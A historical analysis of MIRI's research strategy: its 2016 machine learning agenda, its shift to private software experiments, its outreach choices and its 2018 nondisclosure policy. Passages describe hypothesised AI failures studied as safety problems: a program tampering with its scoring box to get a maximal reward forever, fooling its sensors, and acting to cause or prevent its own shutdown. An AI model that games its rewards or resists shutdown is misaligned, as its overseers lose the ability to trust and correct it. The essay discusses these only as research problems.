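In 2015 Soares gave a reason that is not among the four explanations, and it accounts for MIRI's lack of interest in machine learning better than they do. He divided the open problems of AI into those that people know how to solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those that they would not know how to solve even with a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI worked on the second type, and found such problems by asking what it would still be unable to do "even if the challenge were far simpler".

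By this standard, much machine learning research belonged to the first type. Soares described an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a limited version of AIXI could master the box by brute force. It would treat every possible program up to some length as a guess about how the box works, discard the programs that don't fit what it has observed, and choose the answers that the remaining programs predict will score highest.

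The same method would work for a box that asks questions about conversations and, roughly speaking, for any problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Soares did not claim that this made practical vision or language programs easy. He said that language processing was nowhere near solved in practice, but MIRI left that kind of difficulty to others.

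The box has to be indestructible because the program would otherwise probably open it and make it give the highest score forever. The method also cannot pursue a goal in the outside world, such as Soares's test case of making diamond. It uses each guess only to predict scores, without examining what the guess contains. A program that makes diamond would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and still recognise them after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

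Soares wrote that researchers were extending the abilities of deep neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well, though others were trying to develop one. He acknowledged that trial and error had produced many useful applications, but for a superintelligent system he considered extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient". He guessed that neural network researchers could have gone quite far without probability theory, but would have had a harder time designing reliable systems because they could not have said when their methods would work or fail. MIRI's researchers tended to believe that similarly large parts of AI theory were still missing.

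On this view, rapid progress in vision and language was no reason for MIRI to change course, since it only made practical what was already possible in principle. The position is consistent, but a practical method can have safety problems of its own, and researchers who always start by assuming unlimited computing power may find those late or not at all. MIRI's next agenda was partly a response to this problem.

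### The machine learning agenda of 2016

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second research programme, to study what would happen if "techniques similar in character to present-day work in ML succeed in creating AGI". Jessica Taylor led it, and Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch spent most of their time on it. MIRI credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas. Taylor and colleagues published the agenda in July, and MIRI planned to spend about half of its research effort on it from then on. Ryan Carey and Stuart Armstrong also worked on the agenda's problems.

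Much of the work concerned task AGI, which carries out limited instructions. MIRI described eight problems and illustrated most of them with an everyday example.

| Problem | Question | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity detection | How can a system notice that its training data does not settle a case? | It has seen tanks only on cloudy days and empty scenes only on sunny ones. Shown a tank in sunshine, it should ask. |
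| Informed oversight | How can a system give people what they need to judge its work? | A person grading a machine-written story cannot easily tell that it is plagiarised. |
| Imitation of humans | How can a system safely copy a person doing a complex task? | If a second program looks for differences between the copy and the person, the system need only copy what that program can detect. |
| Conservative concepts | How can a system make new examples of something without making odd ones? | Having studied 100 burritos, it should not make a tiny one because tiny ones are cheap. |
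| Environmental goals | How can a goal concern the world and not the system's sensors? | The system should put a strawberry in the room, not fool its camera into seeing one. |
| Low impact | How can a system avoid large side effects? | Told to build a house for a homeless family, it should not demolish the neighbours' houses for materials. |
| Mild optimisation | How can a system be made not to try too hard? | It stops when it has achieved the goal well enough. |
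| Averting instrumental pressures | How can a system lack the urge to gain resources or protect itself? | It has no incentive either to cause or to prevent its own shutdown. |

Some of the agenda's problems addressed the same danger in different ways. In *New paper* (2016), the MIRI post that presented the agenda, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that detects ambiguity recognizes that its training didn't establish whether cats are food, and asks. A robot with conservative concepts assumes that they aren't, because it is safer to underestimate how many things are food. MIRI hoped that a system with several such safeguards would deserve much more confidence than a system with only one, and that some safeguards would remain if others proved unworkable.

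Solving the first three problems in the table would reduce risk by keeping people involved in the system's decisions, though the system could do somewhat less alone. The other five concern cases where people cannot supervise it. Soares and Fallenstein had already included ambiguity, low impact and the shutdown button in their 2014 agenda, under error tolerance and value learning. MIRI made little progress in either area in 2015, when value learning was a low priority. The new programme therefore took up the part of the old agenda that MIRI had neglected, and added the assumption that AGI would be a trained system.

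### How MIRI justified two agendas

MIRI intended Taylor's new agenda to help most if AGI came fairly soon and developed fairly directly from existing methods, while agent foundations made no assumption about either. MIRI also compared both agendas with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain had led the same summer. In agent foundations, MIRI started with the least understood problems, because those would probably need the most work and might change how people saw the rest. Amodei and Olah started with the long-term problems that applied most directly to existing systems, because those were easiest to connect to existing research. Taylor's agenda was closer to machine learning than agent foundations was, but less concerned with the systems of 2016 than *Concrete Problems* was.

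In August, MIRI (2016) said the programme's purpose was to develop "formal models and theoretical tools", so the work was still mainly theory, although its subject was machine learning. Taylor said in October that MIRI's researchers typically supposed they had some capability, such as access to extremely powerful machine learning, and asked how they would use it to get a particular outcome, whereas most AI researchers asked how to build a practical system that got the outcome.

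In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI 2016), a reader asked why MIRI was moving into machine learning if it wanted to do what the existing AI community would not. Taylor thought the topics in her agenda were quite neglected, though others might have got to them later. She considered work for the case where AGI came soon even more neglected, because less safety research would be finished in time. She also said that machine learning systems were concrete and so easier to think about, and that good early papers could give others something to build on. Finally, she wrote that alignment researchers should not ignore "huge theoretically-relevant parts of the problem", and that she would find it hard to think about alignment at all without considering how people might train learning systems with feedback.

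Her answer is the most direct argument for studying machine learning that MIRI published in these years. It counts against the idea that MIRI as a whole thought such work would not carry over. It is unclear why no one at MIRI had made the argument in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein were already proposing that machines learn human values from training data.

Another reader said that MIRI's strategy had changed dramatically since 2014. Soares disagreed, writing that the big open problems he had listed in 2015 were still the priorities and that the second agenda was a "natural consequence" of hiring researchers with their own perspectives. In May, however, MIRI had justified the same agenda by the progress of deep learning. Both reasons may be true, but if the agenda was a response to the state of AI, MIRI should have continued it as long as deep learning continued to advance, whereas an agenda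 that existed because of particular researchers could be expected to end when they left.

MIRI's leaders also regarded the machine learning agenda as preparation for the worse case. In his autumn 2016 fundraiser post, Soares described MIRI as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless people developed methods "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". He thought that people could align only a small share of the possible smarter-than-human systems, and that an additional alignment researcher could do most good by helping to make sure that the first AGI was one of them. Most of MIRI's work was therefore meant to introduce ideas that might draw developers towards such designs. In the comments, a participant who agreed with Soares explained that the machine learning agenda, which took up half of MIRI's effort, was for a more pessimistic scenario,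 in which little time remained and AI was hardly more principled than the deep learning of the day.

### Shorter timelines in 2017

MIRI announced a change of view on 30 April 2017. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had concluded that AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought. It gave four examples of the evidence:

- AI research was visibly more exciting and better funded, and would attract more talented people.
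- Researchers were more willing to think about general intelligence, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made it their stated goal.
- Groups associated with AGI showed clearer signs that the work could be profitable.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best.

Only the last of these, AlphaGo, concerns what AI could do. MIRI was impressed that existing methods had met so few obstacles in a game people find so hard, though it did not regard AlphaGo as a great conceptual advance. It therefore lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI still needed to rival people in other areas. One board game is weak evidence about general intelligence, but MIRI presented these four as examples, not a complete list.

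The announced change was also modest. MIRI's researchers disagreed, but on average they considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. As a group, they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by then.

In its research, MIRI therefore gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would share features with existing machine learning, since people had less time to invent anything else. This weakens the claim that MIRI had been neutral before, though a neutral organisation could also change its emphasis in response to new information. On the same day, MIRI advertised for software engineers, with a focus on machine learning projects.

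### How the machine learning agenda ended

MIRI reduced Taylor's programme, although the programme should have become more valuable if AGI was more likely to come soon and from machine learning. MIRI reported in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, that four full-time researchers had joined, and that its research priorities had shifted somewhat to reflect these changes. It gave another reason in *2017 in review* (November 2018), saying that the problems were still highly important but that work on them had so far proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It added that the programme's researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms.

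In 2017, MIRI gave the change of staff as the reason. It stated its judgement about tractability later, but could have formed it earlier, because Soares scored MIRI's progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and MIRI published the scores in April 2017. MIRI counted most work on the machine learning agenda under the last two rows.

| Area | 2015: predicted, achieved | 2016: predicted, achieved | 2017: predicted |
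|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and learning from inside the world | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

Soares had hoped for modest progress in both areas in 2016, and by his own scoring there was less. He recorded his low predictions for 2017 on 21 March, so he already expected little from this work some months before MIRI reported the departures. But the scores are weak evidence that the problems were intractable. He was marking his own organisation, he scored each area by its single largest result, and the new programme had existed for only part of 2016. He also based his 2017 predictions partly on how many hours MIRI planned to put in, so a low score could mean that it had already decided to do less work. By April Taylor herself was working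 with two colleagues on a different question, whether idealised methods of prediction can give rise to parts with goals of their own. MIRI considered that question closest to the older agenda.

The programme ended gradually. MIRI held a workshop on it in 2017. In its December 2017 fundraiser post, MIRI listed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", one of four headings into which Garrabrant had reorganised agent foundations. By then the agenda was no longer a separate half of MIRI's research, though MIRI said in late 2018 that it still returned to the problems regularly. The half of MIRI's plan meant for an AGI built with ordinary deep learning had lasted about a year, and MIRI gave it up as it was coming to think such an AGI more likely.

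### Software in place of a second theory

In 2017 MIRI began new research directions that pursued the other part of its 2016 thinking, the search for better methods. That December it said it wanted to "experiment and explore some ideas in implementation". It hoped to hire around ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, and was particularly interested in people with machine learning experience. Its first two engineering hires had worked at Google and at a search startup. MIRI warned donors that most things tried in experiments do not work.

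In November 2018 Soares described the programme without its technical details, which MIRI kept private. Researchers were building software systems to test their intuitions, and tools for repeating the process quickly. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares himself, and he named three themes.

The most ambitious was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent is so widely useful because it needs only a score and a way to tell which small changes improve it. But it produces a mass of numbers that nobody designed, and people cannot easily tell from them what the system is doing. MIRI wanted an equally versatile method that produced systems people could understand and align from the start. It did not aim to match machine learning in speed or efficiency, and Soares said its programs would not be sorting cat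 pictures any time soon. He knew that many attempts of this sort were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but thought MIRI's had a chance.

A second theme was to work out which parts of thinking can be made transparent. MIRI did not want to return to symbolic AI, in which programmers write out facts and rules by hand, or to ignore the kind of processing that neural networks do below the level of words and symbols. The third theme was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than those anyone had yet put into a computer environment.

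The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. In Haskell every expression has a type, such as a number or a function from numbers to lists, and a program whose types do not fit together will not run. Programmers can use types to state what part of a program should do and to catch some mistakes before it runs. Most machine learning researchers used other languages, so the choice made it harder to borrow their tools. Haskell suited a group that cared more about whether its ideas were coherent than about how well its programs performed.

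Soares saw the work as approaching the same problem from new angles, with deconfusion still the goal. He wrote that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new directions either. While working on them, he came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which had grown out of the Löbian obstacle. He also thought that the work "gives out its own guideposts", meaning that results suggested what to try next. MIRI could therefore use good engineers whose research taste differed more from its own, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

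This also explains why MIRI did not try to make current systems more robust. It wanted to understand how a system pursues an objective, which a higher score on a robustness test would not show. But if AGI was likely to come soon from ordinary machine learning, an alternative method would help only if developers adopted it or if MIRI's findings also applied to the methods they already used. Soares hoped to pass on the understanding before anyone built an AGI. He did not explain why a developer in a race would give up a method that worked for one that was slower but easier to understand.

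### Theory and experiment

From 2013 to 2016, MIRI largely chose theory over experiment. Its main products were definitions, theorems and lists of open problems, and even the machine learning agenda was chiefly a request for theory. There were exceptions, such as the work of Fallenstein, Ramana Kumar and Jack Gallagher, who were using proof software to represent a logical system inside itself. By August 2016 MIRI said it was learning a lot from the practical difficulties. Soares wrote in 2018 that Fallenstein had also begun the predecessor of the new directions about three years earlier, so the software programme had its origins in the theoretical period.

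The description is misleading for 2017 to 2020. MIRI called 2017 a transitional year, in which it took on projects that relied much more on programming and experiment while continuing agent foundations as a major focus. Outsiders could easily miss the experiments, because the results MIRI published in 2017 were mostly theoretical and much of the software stayed private. The experiments were also not the kind that most machine learning researchers had in mind, since MIRI built small systems to test its own ideas and hardly studied the large neural networks that other people were training. Critics are therefore wrong to say that MIRI did no experiments in these years, but they have a better case if they say it did few on the leading systems.

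### After the growth of deep learning

Nearly all of the most capable AI systems now come from deep learning. In 2014, one premise was that most practical alignment work could hardly begin because there were no working designs to practise on. That premise no longer holds, because researchers now have systems close enough to AGI for many alignment experiments, though perhaps not for the most important ones. Theory that covers every possible design is also less valuable than it was, since it is worth most when nobody knows which design will succeed. It may still be useful if it applies to trained networks, but researchers have to show that it does.

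In 2018, Soares predicted that systems of this kind would be too opaque to align. He did not predict that they would fail to become powerful, so their power does not refute him, though it does count against the hope that developers would move to a more transparent foundation in time.

In 2013 MIRI had no good way to know that one family of methods would go so far, and AlphaGo surprised it three years later. It is fairer to criticise MIRI for doing too little on learning systems in case they became important. MIRI said it did not know what AGI would look like, and its 2014 agenda already relied on training data to teach a machine human values. Both were reasons to run a small programme on learning systems from the start. When MIRI finally had one, it let the programme lapse after its leader left.

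## Outreach and building a research field

MIRI's statements about outreach seem to contradict one another. In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach. In November 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI's research did not aim at "influence, persuasion, or field-building". Yet in January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that from 2013 MIRI had focused on agent foundations and on helping "the nascent AI alignment field outside MIRI" start well.

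Part of the conflict disappears because Bourgon was not describing the year in which Soares wrote. He treated 2017 to 2020 as a separate period, devoted mainly to the new research directions. The rest comes from using "outreach" for three activities: telling the public about AI risk, finding researchers for MIRI, and helping people elsewhere start work. In 2013 MIRI cut its work for the public while putting more effort into reaching researchers. This is easy to miss because Muehlhauser's review of MIRI's 2013 outreach counted efforts aimed at researchers as research, not outreach.

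### Less outreach to the public

MIRI's reasons in April 2013 were that it was unclear whether more public outreach would add much, and that university groups were better placed to do it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had increased its outreach, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was beginning to do the same. MIRI could not match the prestige of either university, and it cited the press coverage the Cambridge centre had received in November 2012.

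That coverage came too late to have started the change. MIRI says it provisionally decided to reduce outreach in mid-2012, when it began negotiating Singularity University's offer to buy the Singularity Summit. MIRI would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through, so its doubts about outreach were evidently not strong enough to make it close the Summit without a buyer. The reasons MIRI gave in April 2013 do explain why it did not replace the Summit.

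MIRI had better evidence for its doubts by the end of the year. Its staff had given general talks on superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford, three technology companies and the Effective Altruism Summit. Muehlhauser's estimates of the audiences, made from memory, add up to about 195 people. He knew that the Effective Altruism Summit talks had led to donations, but had no specific evidence that the others had helped. He thought that raising the subject at networking events had achieved almost nothing, because most listeners lacked too many of the ideas the argument depends on.

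Muehlhauser was more pleased with "indirect" outreach, which teaches those background ideas without presenting MIRI's mission. His main example was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky was writing while MIRI paid his salary. MIRI distributed more than 2,500 paperback copies of its first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. When people first gave money or did useful research, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had come across MIRI, and this story was the most common answer. Those answers could show where supporters came from, but not what share of readers became supporters. MIRI planned to do less direct outreach and more indirect outreach in 2014, so it was only partly withdrawing from public outreach.

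In June 2014 MIRI said it would leave most public outreach to the Oxford and Cambridge groups, the new Future of Life Institute at MIT, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others. In March 2015 it reported that its own outreach had declined while public attention to its concerns had "massively increased". Muehlhauser gave most of the credit to others, including Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

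### Recruiting researchers

MIRI credited the demand for a technical agenda to other people's outreach and to Russell's conversations with researchers at conferences. It also meant to use the agenda for recruitment.

In its June 2014 plan, MIRI wrote that most of its planned activities would both recruit researchers and help create a field, and that it would put recruitment first where there was a steep trade-off between the two. It argued that people do Friendly AI research best as a full-time career with few distractions, and that only MIRI offered such jobs. This was a good reason for a researcher to join MIRI, but also a reason to help other institutions create similar jobs. As they created them, the argument for joining MIRI became weaker. By 2018, Soares could recommend three other teams to applicants, at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind.

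The plan included tutorials in many cities, and possibly cash prizes and journal advertisements aimed at mathematicians and computer scientists. MIRI would also keep funding a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers and workshops that other people organised. The workshop scheme, MIRIx, paid for mathematicians and computer scientists around the world to meet and study MIRI's research problems.

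| Activity | 2013 | 2014 | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| General talks on superintelligence | At six venues | Four, at effective altruism events | Possible supporters |
| Published interviews with experts | 16 | 54 | The experts themselves, and readers of MIRI's blog |
| Research workshops | 5 | 1 | Researchers and possible recruits |
| MIRIx groups | Not yet begun | 14 active by March 2015, with about 85 people having attended | Researchers outside MIRI |

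MIRI cut its research workshops to one in 2014, partly to give its staff more time for recruitment and partly so that they could write up earlier results. By March 2015 it had four full-time researchers, up from one at the start of 2014. About 25 people had agreed to come to an introductory workshop that summer, and MIRI had not yet sent all the invitations. Muehlhauser nevertheless judged that the research programme had grown less than he wanted, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruitment projects.

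Muehlhauser used the interviews to test MIRI's assumptions, to learn about subjects such as computer hardware, and to get to know researchers who might one day contribute. In its review of the 2013 interviews, MIRI reported that many had led to new relationships with helpful experts. An interview took a few hours of staff time, whereas an in-depth blog post took 10 to 60 hours. MIRI gave interviews lower priority from the middle of 2014 because each new one seemed to add less, and most of the 54 it published that year had begun earlier.

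### Whether academics could do the work

MIRI's leaders disagreed more about helping outsiders than about recruitment. In October 2013 Karnofsky urged them to build a field with the standing of string theory. MIRI (2014) summarized the disagreements from that discussion, several of which concerned academics.

Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem for its importance. He thought they would do good work on Friendly AI if somebody could interest them in it for any other reason. Yudkowsky replied that many things were going wrong, in individuals and in academia as a whole. He had noticed that newcomers who proposed designs for a Friendly AI did not ask, as a computer security expert would, how their designs could fail. Karnofsky and Steinhardt answered that people often say foolish things about a subject before it becomes a developed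 field, and that researchers in a mature field criticise one another even if they are not good at criticising themselves.

Steinhardt and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to hand problems over to academics. They thought a plain-English description would be enough, because academics are trained to formalize problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that, and believed MIRI had to make a problem so precise that it was already 50% or 80% solved before anyone could "farm out" the rest.

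This explains his attachment to MIRI's best-known problem, the Löbian obstacle, which is the difficulty an AI has in proving that its successor can be trusted. In the transcript published by Open Philanthropy, he says that the obstacle might never arise in a real AI. He valued it partly as a way to bring people into the field, because it was precise enough for them to start on and he had found almost no other problem that was.

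Yudkowsky's pessimism drew on the example of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and had tried to engage academics but, in his view, failed. He said this informed much of his strategy. He wanted to leave as much of the community's growth as possible to the Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser, however, said that engaging academia was a large part of how he thought about his job each morning, and that he was confused by the suggestion that the group disagreed about it.

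Muehlhauser followed this up in his plans for 2014. Experienced professors were not asking MIRI which papers to write, but many graduate students were, and some supervisors had told him they spent a lot of time finding good projects for students. He planned to publish short descriptions of projects on AI strategy, promote *Superintelligence* among researchers, and write a reading guide to it. MIRI had already spent more than 100 hours commenting on Bostrom's drafts. Habryka's recollection that MIRI wanted a large public field therefore fits Muehlhauser's plans better than Yudkowsky's.

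Researchers at universities and companies did take up AI safety in growing numbers, which supports Karnofsky and Amodei on one point but doesn't settle whether those researchers worked on the right problems. MIRI had helped to start the field, but in January 2024 Bourgon wrote that MIRI saw the field as mostly working on topics that missed the core difficulties.

Bourgon's sentence about the years from 2013 is broadly accurate, since creating a new field was already one of MIRI's aims in February 2014. But the words "outside MIRI" give the field more prominence than MIRI gave it in June 2014, when it put its own recruitment first.

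### The statement of 2018

In 2018 Soares did not deny that outreach could be valuable, and he acknowledged that MIRI had always done more of it than a typical group of mathematicians. He was describing MIRI's aim "at present", which had changed since autumn 2016, when he described most of MIRI's work as an attempt to introduce ideas that might draw AI developers towards safer designs.

Soares gave two reasons for it. One was that attempts at outreach, influence and field-building already made up a large majority of research motivated by concern about AGI, so MIRI could add more by working directly on the central problems. He also thought MIRI's comparative advantage lay there. He had no figures for this majority, and it depended on a broad definition that included people who chose technical problems with the stated goal of strengthening the field and attracting others to it. By that definition,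 some of MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle in 2013 would have counted as outreach.

The other reason came from his view of deconfusion, the work of making it possible to think clearly about a subject. He thought small groups usually achieve it, that they often have to clear up one confusion before starting on the next, and that the results spread quickly once they make sense. He wrote that AI researchers had begun to take the risks seriously only after the people warning of them had learned to state their case coherently. On this view, MIRI could leave persuasion until it had something clear to pass on.

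His example was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book sets out the arguments clearly, but it also came from a professor at Oxford. In 2014 MIRI had attributed the success of other groups partly to their universities and impressive advisory boards. If prestige helped these ideas to spread, MIRI could not assume that a clear theory would spread by itself.

Soares also explained why MIRI had not decided years earlier to keep most of its results private, a policy that makes it harder to attract researchers and to help outsiders. He wrote that the policy now seemed workable partly because outreach felt less like MIRI's comparative advantage than "in the pre-Puerto-Rico days". He was referring to the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people worried about the long-term risks of AI.

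The remark makes more sense if it is about researchers than if it is about the general public. MIRI had said in April 2013, and again in June 2014, that other groups were better placed to do public outreach. But before the conference, few organisations could tell an interested computer scientist what to work on, and MIRI was just finishing an agenda for that purpose. The drawbacks Soares was discussing also concerned researchers more than the public. On this reading, he was confirming that MIRI had once seen creating a field as part of its job, as Bourgon wrote in 2024.

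MIRI kept recruiting and helping others in 2018. That summer it took 6 interns and 30 Summer Fellows. With the Center for Applied Rationality, it ran workshops of four and a half days called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. Buck Shlegeris helped with recruitment, and the workshops were open to people he thought were probably good enough for a technical job at MIRI, though Soares said their scope was wider than hiring. Shlegeris could also help some programmers take time off to learn new skills. MIRI also offered to fund, or find funding for, any deep and truly new idea in alignment, even one outside its own agenda. Soares's claim that MIRI aimed "simply and only" at research progress was therefore true of what he wanted from its researchers, but not of everything the organisation did.

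### Communications and policy from 2023

By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, partly because politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Bourgon wrote that MIRI's outreach had mostly been to technical audiences, people who might do relevant research. It now wanted to reach policymakers and those who influence them, including the general public.

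He acknowledged that this was a change of priorities but did not present it as a reversal of the 2013 decision. He described it as the latest of several changes in MIRI's history, and wrote that MIRI should simply drop a strategy that turned out to be wrong. He described the years from about 2006 to 2012 as a time of building communities and fields of inquiry, but did not mention the Summit or the decision to do less public outreach. The new campaign also had a different purpose from MIRI's earlier work. The Summit had spread ideas and widened MIRI's network, while the campaign was meant to help bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

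Yudkowsky's view of governments changed more sharply. In October 2013 he ranked dangers by how easy they were to understand, from asteroids through global warming, engineered viruses and nanotechnology to unfriendly AI. In the transcript from Open Philanthropy, he says that the government could understand biotechnology but not nanotechnology, and that AI is "just beyond them". Karnofsky strongly disagreed, saying that it was not hard to win powerful people's support once a technology had implications for national security. Ten years later Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest even at the start of 2023.

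In a footnote to Bourgon's text, a dissenting colleague still made the argument from comparative advantage. The colleague agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but held that MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run was research. The colleague wanted MIRI to aim more of that research at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers in AI companies, and expected more from persuading the companies than from new regulation within the next one to three years.

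## Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

In 2013 MIRI argued for working on mathematics partly because it could publish the results, which well-known mathematicians could read on its blog and discuss within hours. Five years later it decided to keep most of its results private. Soares gave five reasons in November 2018, and fear of helping someone build a dangerous AI was only part of the explanation. Later accounts often mention only that fear, or treat the secrecy as a sign that MIRI was trying to build an AI itself.

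### Caution before 2018

Muehlhauser already worried about publication in 2013. He wrote on LessWrong that more Friendly AI research would leave humanity better off, except to the degree that public progress helped others build an unfriendly AI. He said MIRI was therefore "focused on safely publishable FAI research" for now. Yudkowsky had similar fears and kept some of his own research unpublished.

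MIRI also checked whether some results were dangerous before releasing them. In a passage Soares quoted in 2018, Anna Salamon recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous. She found this striking because the theory had no practical engineering in it. She wrote that MIRI had taken similar care with timeless decision theory, which she considered an even more extreme example.

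In 2017 MIRI went further and withheld a whole line of research. In its April strategy update, MIRI said its new work would be "non-public-facing" until at least late that year. It wanted to avoid bringing AGI closer and to free its researchers' attention. MIRI gave both reasons again when it announced its policy in November 2018. By then, it had been keeping part of its research secret for about a year and a half.

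That November Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would need. MIRI released it only in 2022. One of the six dimensions is "research closure", the ability to keep ideas and code within a trustworthy group. At the lowest of three levels, researchers may keep a dangerous discovery to themselves, but colleagues suspect them of arrogance and point out that somebody else will probably publish it within six months. At the middle level, the leadership allows some researchers to work in a closed group. At the adequate level, everyone on the project agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it.

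Yudkowsky thought that if the key ideas leaked from a project on course to build an alignable AGI, someone else could build a disastrous one with a tenth of the labour. He was setting a standard for organisations such as DeepMind, and did not claim that MIRI's theorems were anywhere near that dangerous. But danger was his only argument for closure, and he made it a year before the policy, when he had no public to persuade. The danger probably mattered more to him than readers of Soares's five reasons would guess.

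### The policy and its five reasons

Researchers at MIRI had previously needed a reason to withhold a result. Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy did not cover all of MIRI's research. In its fundraiser post that month, MIRI (2018) linked to recent public work on agent foundations and promised two larger papers. One was by Soares, on AI systems that can trust their successors, and the other was by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, on inner alignment, their term for whether a trained system ends up with the goals its designers trained it for.

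Soares warned that he was describing his beliefs without always justifying them, and that he did not expect the post to convince every rational reader. Several of his reasons are based on how MIRI's researchers experienced their own work.

Soares's first reason was that MIRI wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe as quickly as possible. This supports the policy only if publishing slowed MIRI down and gave outsiders little in return, as Soares went on to argue. Otherwise, an organisation in a hurry might publish everything so that others could help.

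Soares thought outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas, since he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them. This was partly MIRI's fault. In a footnote, he apologised for his academic papers, which did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about and how the result had helped. Writing clearer papers might have prevented the misunderstandings as well as not publishing would, but it would have taken more of the time he wanted to save.

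The third reason was focus. Writing for outsiders takes time, and researchers who expect an audience also spend effort imagining its objections. Soares observed that people working alone or far from their colleagues had often done the early work in a science, and that many startup founders valued working out of public view. He did not think the extra attention gained by working privately was a major consideration by itself.

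The fourth reason was fear that insights about alignment could make AI more capable. Soares worried about the danger itself and about how the fear affected his researchers. Many of them, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that ideas would not be shared outside except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and took their brainstorming further.

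Those reports are the main evidence Soares offered that secrecy helped research, and they are weak. People may think more freely on any retreat, and he gave no example of a result that they would have missed without secrecy. If he was right, however, MIRI's approach of 2013 had hampered its research, because anyone who looks only for ideas that are safe to publish has to ignore many that are only probably safe. Soares suspected that these might include most of the deep ones.

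The fifth reason was that the policy delayed the safety review. Previously, a researcher worried about an idea might feel obliged to decide whether it was dangerous before telling a colleague. Under the policy, the researcher could tell colleagues at once, and MIRI would need to assess the danger only before sharing the idea widely. Soares thought this helped even when the worry turned out to be paranoid or silly. A reader could therefore accept this reason while doubting that MIRI's work was dangerous, as long as the researchers really were inhibited.

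### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain why he could not tell in advance which results were safe. The first was interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors. A computer that rounds the square root of 2 to 1.41 and then squares it gets 1.9881, with no warning that the right answer is 2. In interval arithmetic, the computer records that the root lies between 1.41 and 1.42. Squaring both ends gives a range from 1.9881 to 2.0164, which contains the right answer and shows how large the error could be.

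The method makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so it can't speed up the matrix multiplications that machine learning depends on. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible and encourage AI developers to build on them.

Soares's other analogy was probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to understand their algorithms, although it does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A theory of how to aim an AI safely might likewise suggest new ways to make AI more capable, in which case Soares was much less sure that publishing it would do good.

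The analogies illustrate how results can be useless to practitioners today, as logical induction was, and still lead to something powerful later. So Soares could hold both that outsiders would gain little from MIRI's ideas and that the ideas might be dangerous. But the analogies do not help estimate how likely that danger is. Probability theory took centuries to contribute to image recognition, and guarding against such distant effects could justify withholding almost any deep result.

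Soares recognised that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence it, so publishing them would pose little danger. The fear of advancing AI is therefore strongest if AGI is far away, while the argument from haste is strongest if it is near. Soares did not have to choose between them, because MIRI's staff disagreed about timing and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. But the two reasons do not both apply fully in the same future, so their strengths should not simply be added together.

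He also valued delay because MIRI could release a result later but could not take one back. In the meantime, it could learn where an idea led, or share it only with groups that took security seriously. He acknowledged that waiting would give others less time to build on the work and might lead them to waste effort rediscovering it.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five costs of the policy, which he expected to be substantial:

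- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them by working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and outside scholars.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and administrative work.

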